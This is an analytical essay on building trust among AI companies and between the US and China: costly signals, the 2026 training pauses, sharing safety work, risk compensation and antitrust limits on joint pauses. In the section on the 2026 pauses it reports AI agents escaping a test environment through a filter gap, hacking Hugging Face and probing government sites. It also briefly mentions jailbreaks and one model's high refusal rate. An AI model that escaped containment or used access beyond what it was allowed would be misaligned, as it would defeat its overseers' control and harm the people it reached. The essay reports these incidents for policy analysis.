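A rival can also try to raise A's trust by giving something up. Suppose A's trust in B starts at 40%, and A thinks that a cooperative B would make a certain concession 90% of the time, while an exploiter would make it 30% of the time. If B makes the concession, A's trust rises to

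(0.4 × 0.9) ÷ (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 ÷ 0.54 = 2/3.

That is just enough, provided a cooperative B is then certain to share. If an exploiter were also 90% likely to make the concession, A's trust would stay at 40%, however much B gave up.

Political scientists call such concessions costly signals, but cost alone doesn't make them convincing. In the two payoff tables, gaining A's trust raises an exploiter's payoff from 1 to 5 and a cooperative rival's from 2 to 4. The exploiter would give up as much as 4 for that trust and the cooperative rival only 2, so spending money proves little. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) found that reassurance works if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation, so a convincing concession gives up something that a cheat would need.

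Kydd's book applies this to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who took dramatic and often unilateral steps in the late 1980s to disengage from Europe. These steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans, because an expansionist leader would not have taken them. The case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as a test of it, since a model of this kind can explain almost any behaviour if we assume the right beliefs.

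Scholars disagree about how often a suitable concession exists. In Yoder and Haynes's (2020) account of the debate, one school thinks states have to assume the worst about each other, so even two harmless states end up as rivals. Another thinks harmless states should always be able to find a concession large enough to be believed but small enough to risk. With AI, a pause long enough to be convincing may also be long enough to lose the lead.

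### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that an AI agent in a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot outside. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. OpenAI permanently abandoned that training run, while ChatGPT and its service for developers continued as normal. The company had already paused some training for two weeks during the summer, after its agents hacked the startup Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026).

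A company that planned to exploit its rivals would probably have paused too, because it would still need models it can contain and would face the same pressure from lawmakers. OpenAI announced the September pause five days after it began, which suggests that reassuring competitors was not the main purpose. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). That is evidence that OpenAI takes containment seriously, but not that it would hold back for as long as a rival did.

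Anthropic doesn't seem to have taken the summer pause as an invitation to pause too. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Anthropic's own measures are more informative, because no accident forced them. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. Work on its next generation of models, planned for November, would now start in January, and the company would use the time to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future ones (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). This wait is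 meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their more capable successors.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would put back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thought this estimate slightly too low. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty.

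So the delay hurts Anthropic's business more than its position in a race to superintelligence. The timing limited even the harm to its business, because Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier (Ortutay, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The announcement could lower its share price but not the amount it had raised.

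Companies also have selfish reasons for restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that competitors adopt them when they see candidates choosing Anthropic because of them. If so, restraint may spread without any trust, but Anthropic's restraint is weaker evidence of how it would treat a rival that made itself vulnerable. A company could also announce a 14-day wait and secretly ignore it, although at Anthropic, embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access like an employee's) might notice.

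Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior leaders in capability research. This attracted less attention than other signals, but it may be the best sign that the company does not intend to sprint ahead, because a company that did would want to keep those people in their previous roles. Anthropic could move them back, but many employees would know.

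### Is two weeks too short to matter?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day waiting period is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that Anthropic would lose control of its AI after six more generations of models, an assumption he considered optimistic. Six waiting periods add up to only 84 days. He compared Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

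Lifland also wants much more than two weeks, but called the wait "non-negligible" and valued it as practice. Amodei presents the two-week wait as an experiment and wants the law to impose a longer wait on every company, starting at perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of most white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

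Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei's condition makes sense in an assurance game, where waiting alone can be worse than not waiting at all. But if Häggström is right about the danger, the payoffs are different. A company that expects the race to end in catastrophe gives up almost nothing of value by leaving it, so it has almost no exposure and needs no trust to stop. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Häggström disagree mainly about the danger, so reassurance from OpenAI would not settle their disagreement.

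### Would an American pause reassure China?

The AI Futures Project wants a pause that would send a signal to Beijing as well as to other companies. Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe would require many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and Beijing is determined to race, he thinks American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing.

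A pause would be a convincing signal if it used up much of the American lead, because a government bent on dominating China would be unlikely to give that up. Such a government could still pause for a few weeks, so a pause that short would not be convincing. The plan to resume development reduces the risk to the United States, but it also means the country gives up less by pausing, which makes the pause somewhat less persuasive.

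Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping chip export controls. McGuire is more pessimistic in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* (Council on Foreign Relations). He expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith on AI safety and thinks only a narrow dialogue, combined with maximum pressure through export controls, will change its calculations. If he is right, China sees the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and a generous gesture would only help it catch up. Lifland would in effect pause and negotiate to find out whether McGuire is right. This would give up part of the lead, but it would also produce evidence about China's preferences that a narrow dialogue under pressure might not.

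It also matters whether a company or a government pauses, because AI companies' motives may differ from those of their home governments, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out. While OpenAI's training was on hold in September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Chinese officials who wanted to know American intentions had more reason to listen to the president than to OpenAI. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 treated the pause as a response to repeated accidents and didn't suggest it was a gesture towards China. That was the natural reading, though one newspaper's coverage can't establish how the Chinese government understood the pause.

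### How each side reads the other

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

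Some Americans, in turn, suspect a Chinese trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and was also in Geneva, urged the Trump administration to be clear-eyed about Chinese aims. The newspaper described a familiar pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. Washington came to believe that agreements on China's entry into the World Trade Organization and on cybersecurity had disadvantaged American companies. Even at Anthropic, which favours diplomacy, some people worried that China would use talks to entangle American companies just as they were about to succeed.

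Both suspicions have some basis, because a permanent cap on capabilities could keep China behind, while a temporary slowdown could help it catch up. A proposal that leaves the gap roughly unchanged, such as an exchange of accident reports, gives each side less reason to look for a hidden motive.

American experts also disagree about whether China is trying to build AGI. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said that China sees several races and concentrates on applying AI across its economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment described the suspicion in the American AI community that this focus is "a fake out for an AGI program hidden in the mountains". Most insiders think that China's stated priorities are genuine, but Remler doubts that it fell behind by choice. He said that Chinese researchers were impressed "to the point of despair"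 by Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026, and that leaders of China's top AI laboratories complained of too little computing power. China would have little reason to exploit an American pause if it doesn't want AGI, but much more if it wants AGI and lacks only the chips.

In *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the scholar Cai warned that "AI security" could become an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. She also described a paradox in which each country seeks safety through a technological lead but makes both less secure. Xiao, another scholar, said that talk of an "AI race" increases mistrust.

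Yet Chinese views of the danger seem to have changed. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, warned that a loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, and cited Mythos as an example of rapid progress. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had dismissed much the same concern two years earlier. Sullivan also thought Chinese leaders had become more concerned. But this evidence is indirect, since it consists of former American officials' impressions and essays by Chinese experts who influence domestic debate but do not speak for their government.

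### Can scientists build trust between governments?

Researchers and other private citizens from China and the United States also meet in Track II talks, which are discussions held outside government. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan argued that neither country should race ahead without discussing the dangers with the other. Sullivan considered Track II talks valuable, but no substitute for direct contact between the governments, even if that contact was modest at first.

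Friendly relations between scientists are not a costly signal of a government's intentions, because a government that planned to cheat would also be happy to let its researchers attend conferences, and might learn something useful from them. Scientists can do more by changing what governments believe about the danger of advanced AI, which may turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where trust can help.

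The events of 2026 provide limited evidence that governments listen to scholars. Xiao proposed a way to communicate about AI incidents in May, and the American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set one up. But American officials were already discussing an emergency channel before the May summit, and the Los Angeles Times attributed the renewed interest to alarm over the Mythos model. Xi had seemed serious about such a channel as early as 2023, when he met Biden in California. Alarm over the model probably influenced the two governments more than scholars did, although the scholars had practical suggestions ready.

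A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review proposed that the official dialogue should let each side see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing in response, without requiring the United States to trust Beijing. This modest aim would suit scientists as well. If American officials learned that their Chinese counterparts feared the same accident, they would have a reason to trust China more.

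## Which safety work can be shared with a rival

If American and Chinese officials agreed to share safety work, they would still have to decide what to send. An accident report, a test of what a model knows about biological weapons and a method for training obedient models all count as safety work, but a rival could use them in very different ways.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compared the risks to a country of working with a rival on several areas of technical AI safety research. They first reviewed why rivals have cooperated on strategic technology in the past. Some dangers cross borders, so neither side can manage them alone. A country with a technological lead may give a safety device to its rival because it is safer if both have one. Sometimes rivals want to reassure each other. Under the Open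 Skies Treaty, countries let others fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Some projects cost more than a single country wants to pay, which helps explain why the United States and Russia became partners in the International Space Station.

The last reason is probably the weakest for AI safety, since the United States and China can each afford their own research. Pooling money doesn't guarantee speed either. ITER, a fusion project that includes several rival powers, is nine years behind schedule.

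### Four risks and four areas of research

A government that considers joint safety research faces four risks, according to Bucknall and colleagues. The work may advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. It may help the rival catch up. It may reveal secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid that researchers study in order to protect it. Finally, it may give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The paper rates four areas of research against these risks:

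| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

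Verification methods are well suited to sharing because they confirm a claim already made. If a company says how much computing power it used to train a model, a rival can check the figure without learning anything about how to train a better model. The two sides can also agree in advance what the method may reveal, as the parties to the Open Skies Treaty did with sensors. Each side will also find it easier to trust a tool that it helped to build. The main danger is a backdoor that lets one side fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws in them.

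Protocols are written procedures, such as a format for reporting accidents or a list of steps to take before releasing a model. They are even more suitable for sharing with a rival because they mostly record common knowledge. Rivals could start from the safety frameworks that Western developers have published and the voluntary safety commitments that a Chinese government think tank has collected from leading Chinese companies. Countries sometimes use international standards to favour their own industries. The paper gives examples of China doing so but regards them as exceptions.

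Protocols carry little risk, but a document containing only common knowledge may not make anyone much safer. The paper rates the risks of cooperation and leaves its benefits to later research. It also considers only areas where cooperation has begun or has prominent supporters, which may be why it rates no risk above moderate. Its authors all worked at Western institutions, and Chinese officials might worry more than they did about foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres.

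### Applying the framework to four examples

An incident report is one of the safer things to share if the developer chooses the details carefully. After OpenAI's agent escaped from its test environment in September, for example, the company could safely have told a Chinese developer that its network filters had a gap. Describing the gap precisely would have been dangerous until engineers had closed it. A full account of what the agent could do would also have shown how advanced OpenAI's unreleased systems were, and in some of the race models, knowing this makes rivals take more risks.

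The US and Chinese governments could start by defining what counts as an incident. Bucknall and colleagues say that a reporting protocol should specify how serious an incident must be, what information to share and who should receive it. As of mid-November, the two governments had not publicly answered most of these questions for their incident channel. Writing down the answers would not require either government to reveal technical secrets.

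A dangerous-capability test is harder to share because some of its parts could help a rival. Its general design is fairly harmless, but its questions may contain specialist knowledge about weapons, and a country trying to build a dangerous model could use the scores to measure its progress. The test may also include elicitation techniques, which get the best possible performance out of a model and can improve ordinary models too. For example, researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the same instruction into their products.

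The Canadian AI Safety Institute has proposed a sensible compromise called "selective disclosure". Evaluators would publish a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive biological, chemical or cyber data and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of training data, where they would make later scores meaningless. But a rival that sees only the method has to trust the result. Early experiments with secure computing environments suggest that one party could test another's model without revealing the questions, which would ease that problem.

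An alignment training method is the riskiest of the four examples to share. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and developers use their choices to train it to give the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers and more useful as a product. Bucknall and colleagues cite RLHF as a case where safety research improves performance, though they don't rate training methods in their table. By their criteria, a new method of this kind could advance capabilities everywhere and help a rival catch up.

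However, the United States could hardly protect its lead by keeping the basic method from China, since the paper they cite on this point came from researchers at Peking University. The argument for secrecy is stronger for a new method that makes models much more reliable than for one that only reveals whether a model is deceiving its overseers, which would add little to a product.

Interpretability tools help researchers examine a model's internal calculations to learn how it reaches its answers. Bucknall and colleagues don't rate these tools separately, but they cite one, NNsight, as an example of research infrastructure. A developer that shares such software reveals very little about its own models, because the recipient runs it on different ones. The developer's findings from using the software are much more sensitive, since they might show how its best model works. The tool could help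 a rival improve its models, though probably not by much. The risk of a backdoor in the tool is smaller if the code is public.

### Locks for nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone without the right code from detonating a nuclear weapon. American cities would have been among the likely targets of an unauthorised Soviet launch, so the United States had a selfish reason to help. Bucknall and colleagues take this case from *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. They say the sharing was possible because both sides saw the benefit and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

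The United States later declined to share the locks with China in the 1990s and with Pakistan after 2001, partly because officials feared that sharing the technology would reveal too much about American weapons. By then engineers were building the locks deep into the warheads, so it was harder to explain the locks without also explaining the warheads.

American officials were more willing to help other countries guard their nuclear materials, because fences, radiation detectors and careful accounts of plutonium reveal less about how a weapon works. Securing a stockpile takes more than a written description, so in the 1990s staff from American laboratories worked alongside Russian colleagues for years to install equipment and train people to use it. A similar exchange with Chinese laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of espionage. The United States and China tried again in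 2016, when they opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official cooperation has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, but experts from both countries met at the centre in July 2026.

Ding explains the difference partly by tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and can't fully write down. One country can send another a drawing of a simple lock, but for a complex system it may also have to send the engineers, who may reveal more than their government intended. These transfers therefore depend on relationships between scientists, which take years to build and which a political dispute can quickly destroy.

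A form for reporting AI incidents is easy to share because anyone can read it and use it. Training a model to behave well takes more tacit knowledge, since researchers learn from many failed attempts which data and settings work. Interpretability falls in between, because anyone can copy the software, but it takes experience to tell a meaningful pattern from a coincidence. The methods a rival could learn the most from may therefore require the closest contact to share.

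RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws two lessons from the nuclear locks. Experts should start meeting early, because their contacts may make cooperation possible later. But the United States should take care not to improve China's AI while making it safer, and may do better to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical matters. These recommendations are in tension, because experts who cannot discuss technical matters will find it hard to build the kind of relationship that helped in the nuclear cases.

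### Can safety help make a rival bolder?

Even if a rival learns only how to make AI safer, it may use that knowledge to take more risk. Economists call this risk compensation. For example, drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster. Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled the problem for AI in a 2022 working paper, and Modeling Cooperation, a research group that worked with Trager, turned the model into an interactive website.

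As a simplified example, suppose a company can choose how powerful to make its AI, and each point of performance lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by 10 percentage points. The company's gain equals its AI's performance if there is no disaster, and zero if there is one. Its best choice is a performance of 5, which gives a 50% chance of avoiding disaster and an expected gain of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. At 4 or 6, the expected gain would be 2.4.

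Now suppose a rival shares a discovery that halves the danger, so each point of performance lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by only 5 percentage points. If the company kept performance at 5, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise to 75%, and its expected gain would be 3.75. Raising performance to 10 would return that chance to 50% but increase the expected gain to 5, so the company does better by using the entire safety improvement to build a more powerful system. The world is then no safer, and may be worse off if that system can do more damage.

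The result changes if something prevents the company from raising performance so far:

| Situation | Performance chosen | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 5 | 50% |
| After it, with no limit | 10 | 50% |
| After it, with a limit of 6 | 6 | 70% |
| After it, with a limit of 5 | 5 | 75% |

The limit could be technical. Modeling Cooperation describes a point beyond which better performance becomes too expensive. A company already at that point can't respond to a safety improvement by increasing performance, so total risk falls. A careless company is more likely to be at that point, so it may gain more safety from the same discovery than a careful one. If performance could never exceed 4, for example, the company would choose 4 both before and after the discovery, and the chance of avoiding disaster would rise from 60% to 80%.

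The size of the improvement also matters. If performance is limited to 6, a small discovery that cut the risk added by each point from 10 percentage points to 9 would not make the AI safer, because the company would raise performance to about 5.6 and return to a 50% chance of disaster. A larger discovery would let the company reach the limit, and any further improvement would make the AI safer.

In this example, risk compensation occurs even though the company has no competitors. Modeling Cooperation says that competition, weak regulation and harm that falls on outsiders often make it worse. In a few versions of the model, a safety discovery increases total risk, but only under assumptions that the group considers unlikely in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safety research will lead to new technologies that raise the limit on performance.

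A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether risk compensation applies to AI. People can respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk only if fear of the risk was holding them back. The commenter didn't think AI developers were showing much restraint and thought they might never do so. That objection is weaker after the pauses of 2026. Better containment methods from another company might have let OpenAI resume training sooner, in which case safety work would have shortened the pause as well as making the training safer.

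Whether a rival is ahead or behind may matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, with the maximum risk varying between groups. As the title indicates, participants turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. The behaviour of volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would act, but the finding fits the earlier argument that a trailing state may gamble. It also gives the leader a reason to choose safety work that won't provoke the rival into a closer race.

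The bottom row of the table suggests that two rivals can solve this problem by agreeing to limit performance. Neither can then turn a safety discovery into a more powerful system, so they get its full benefit. In this model, sharing safety work succeeds because capabilities are limited, although the two measures are often treated as alternatives, with sharing as the easier first step.

### What governments already exchange

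The most developed government exchange, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, does not include China. It began in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint tests. In the first, a pilot, it tested a model on two software platforms to see how the choice of method affected the results. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reports that Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages.

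The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which can use software tools to carry out tasks. In one of the two parts described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, participants used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages to see whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist with fraud. The better of the two agents behaved safely in at most 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. An earlier exercise based on conversations produced scores of around 99%, although the models and tasks were different. A model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do something harmful when it has tools.

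The participants also tried using two other AI models to judge the agents' behaviour. The models disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient in most languages. If two countries wanted to accept each other's test results, they would need to know who or what had judged the agents.

The second part tested two models on hacking tasks. Faults in the test environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities. Doubling the amount of text a model could process on each attempt made almost no difference. Rivals could easily mistake differences in such details of method for a difference in danger, or for an attempt to cheat.

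Even these friendly governments limited what they revealed by using public tests and not naming the models. The network said it was more interested in the methods than in the scores. The same precautions would suit a test with China. The United States was not listed as a participant in the third exercise, though it hosted a meeting of the network in San Diego in December 2025. Allies also compete over standards, and after the meeting the US AI testing centre said it would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, according to NIST (2026), the American standards agency that runs the centre.

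In July 2026 the members met in Seoul as the network completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). It explains how to choose a test, make results comparable, and find and correct errors. It also covers elicitation, which Bucknall and colleagues consider one of the more sensitive parts of testing. The members evidently thought general advice on elicitation was safe to publish, and Chinese evaluators can read it without joining the network. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members plan to work on guidance for testing agents next.

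Scientists from both China and the United States contributed to the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which grew out of a conference in April 2025. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. The consensus doesn't commit any government to sharing results, but it shows that researchers from rival countries can agree on which problems are worth solving. The Chinese and US governments also took part in an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in May 2024 with the support of 30 countries.

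### Technical exchange or talks about pacing?

American think tanks disagree about how much further Washington and Beijing should go. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, by MacCarthy and Schonander, published by the Brookings Institution in July 2026, proposes a modest exchange between technical experts. Each side would explain how it tests models for a few specific dangers, such as help with hacking or weapons, and how it reduces them. Neither would have to give anything in return. MacCarthy and Schonander compare this to the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, in which each president affirmed a policy his country would have followed anyway.

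MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude the subjects most likely to cause a quarrel. The United States would not offer to relax its chip controls, press China to restrict its open-source models, or give Chinese institutions access to the best American models. Access is particularly sensitive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the Mythos model to find weaknesses in their software, had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries by July, but none was Chinese. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that access might help China defend itself against hackers, but consider it politically impossible.

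Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which the Washington think tank published in September, is more ambitious. It wanted the two governments to discuss slowing AI development, and it recommended five steps:

- open an emergency channel for AI safety concerns
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down
- set up a working group on pacing
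- declare that research on alignment and control should be public
- issue a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control

The September summit produced the emergency channel, but pacing was always going to be harder. Two weeks earlier, Bessent had said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

The Center for American Progress argues that the United States and China don't need to trust each other to discuss pacing AI development, only to recognise the danger. An AI that nobody could control might threaten the Chinese Communist Party's rule. Party leaders may think such an AI is most likely to come from an American company in a hurry, so they have good reason to ask how the United States is preventing it. The think tank recommended that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and let the Chinese ask questions.

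The think tank also saw an opportunity in a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. CCTV asked both sides to distinguish real security threats from ordinary technological competition, and said any rules must apply to American companies too. The think tank replied that the United States already restricted some of its own companies' releases, while exempting Chinese open-source models.

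The boldest of the five recommendations is to publish alignment and control research. The think tank wants the United States to consider this even if China publishes nothing, because safer Chinese models would make Americans safer. The United States shared its nuclear locks for the same reason. Many Chinese models are also open for anyone to download and modify, so an improvement to them could spread widely. But the claim that better alignment gives no long-term competitive advantage is too broad, since RLHF also made models more useful. The case for publishing is much stronger for methods that detect deception or contain a dangerous model than for those that also make models more useful.

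MacCarthy and Schonander would also include alignment and control in their exchange, so the main disagreement is about pacing. They think limits should wait until the two sides have rebuilt some trust. Keeping the technical talks separate makes sense, because officials who treat every test method as a bargaining chip may end up sharing nothing. But risk compensation is a good reason not to wait too long before discussing limits, since an exchange that makes each model safer could also give both countries the confidence to build more dangerous ones. The governments could let experts exchange testing methods without conditions while other officials discuss pacing, so that a failure in one set of talks would not end the other.

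## Cooperation between AI companies

The largest American AI companies began sharing some of their safety work while governments were still deciding what to exchange. They have cooperated most in warning each other about specific dangers, and two of them have tested each other's models. But by December 2026 they had not announced any agreement to slow AI development, although several of their leaders had said it should be slower. The main reasons are rivalry between the companies and competition law.

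### Warnings about shared dangers

Leading AI developers launched the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit organisation, in July 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to warn each other about dangers that are specific to frontier AI. Their lawyers and technical experts had spent about a year working out what it should cover. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

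- **Flaws** include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, and corrupted training data.
- **Threats** include people who try to gain access to a model or manipulate it.
- **Capabilities of concern** include a model's ability to help with biological weapons, hack into computers or act without human direction.

Only members receive the information, so Elon Musk's company xAI and the Chinese developers do not. The members also limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety. None of the three categories covers prices, release dates or the speed of development.

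Rival AI companies have good reason to warn each other about jailbreaks, because the same trick often works on several companies' models. The company giving the warning takes little risk, since knowing about a jailbreak does little to help anyone build a better product. A warning about a capability of concern is more sensitive because it also reveals how advanced the developer's models are.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. This is the Forum's assessment of its own work. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum announced no penalty for members that withhold information. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protections to encourage companies to share more.

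### Two rivals test each other's models

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used its own tests and relaxed some of the usual safeguards around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

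Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic had a commercial reason to find fault with o3, so its favorable finding is more convincing than the same finding from OpenAI would have been.

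The two companies tested only publicly released models. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix faults before they harmed anyone. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, cites a legal analysis suggesting that fear of antitrust law may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. Commercial secrecy could explain their exclusion just as well, since a company that tests a rival's next model learns what it will soon compete against.

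### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law protects customers from companies that stop competing with each other. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American courts might apply it to AI safety. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that pauses on its own has made no agreement, so OpenAI's pause in September 2026 raised little legal difficulty.

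Courts usually judge agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to exchange jailbreaks would probably pass, because each company remains free to build and sell whatever it likes. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts refuse to hear any justification for them. These include price-fixing and also agreements to limit output, because customers then get less than competition would have given them.

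A judge could easily see an agreement between companies to slow down as a limit on output, because they would develop and release less than they otherwise would. Even under the rule of reason, a safety justification might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence. The court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition is good, and that companies could not overrule that decision.

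Felstead thinks AI might deserve different treatment, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were never the companies' customers. A court might agree, but a company that relied on that argument would risk years of litigation and, if it lost, would have to pay three times the damage it had caused. Federal officials could not remove that risk by promising not to sue, because customers and state governments can bring their own cases.

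The risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes once they have met agreed safety standards. The scheme comes in several versions:

| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk |
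|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Each company has a separate contract with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Higher, because one company's failed test stops another company's work |
| The companies agree with each other to pause | Highest, because a court may see an illegal limit on output |
| A law requires every company to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

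A pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify each other, check compliance and punish defection. But these steps would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

Legal risk can even turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the companies in the earlier assurance game are deciding whether to slow down rather than whether to share. Each company gets 4 if both slow down and 3 if it races while the other slows. If the danger of a lawsuit lowers the payoff from mutual restraint by half a point, to 3.5, a company gains only 0.5 by matching its rival. With an exposure of 2, it has to be 80% sure that its rival will slow down, up from 67%. If the legal danger lowers the payoff by 1.5 points, mutual restraint is worth only 2.5, and each company would rather race even if it were certain that the other would slow down.

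An antitrust waiver would let AI companies agree to slow down without the risk of breaking antitrust law. It wouldn't oblige any company to slow down, and the companies would still have to trust or check each other.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

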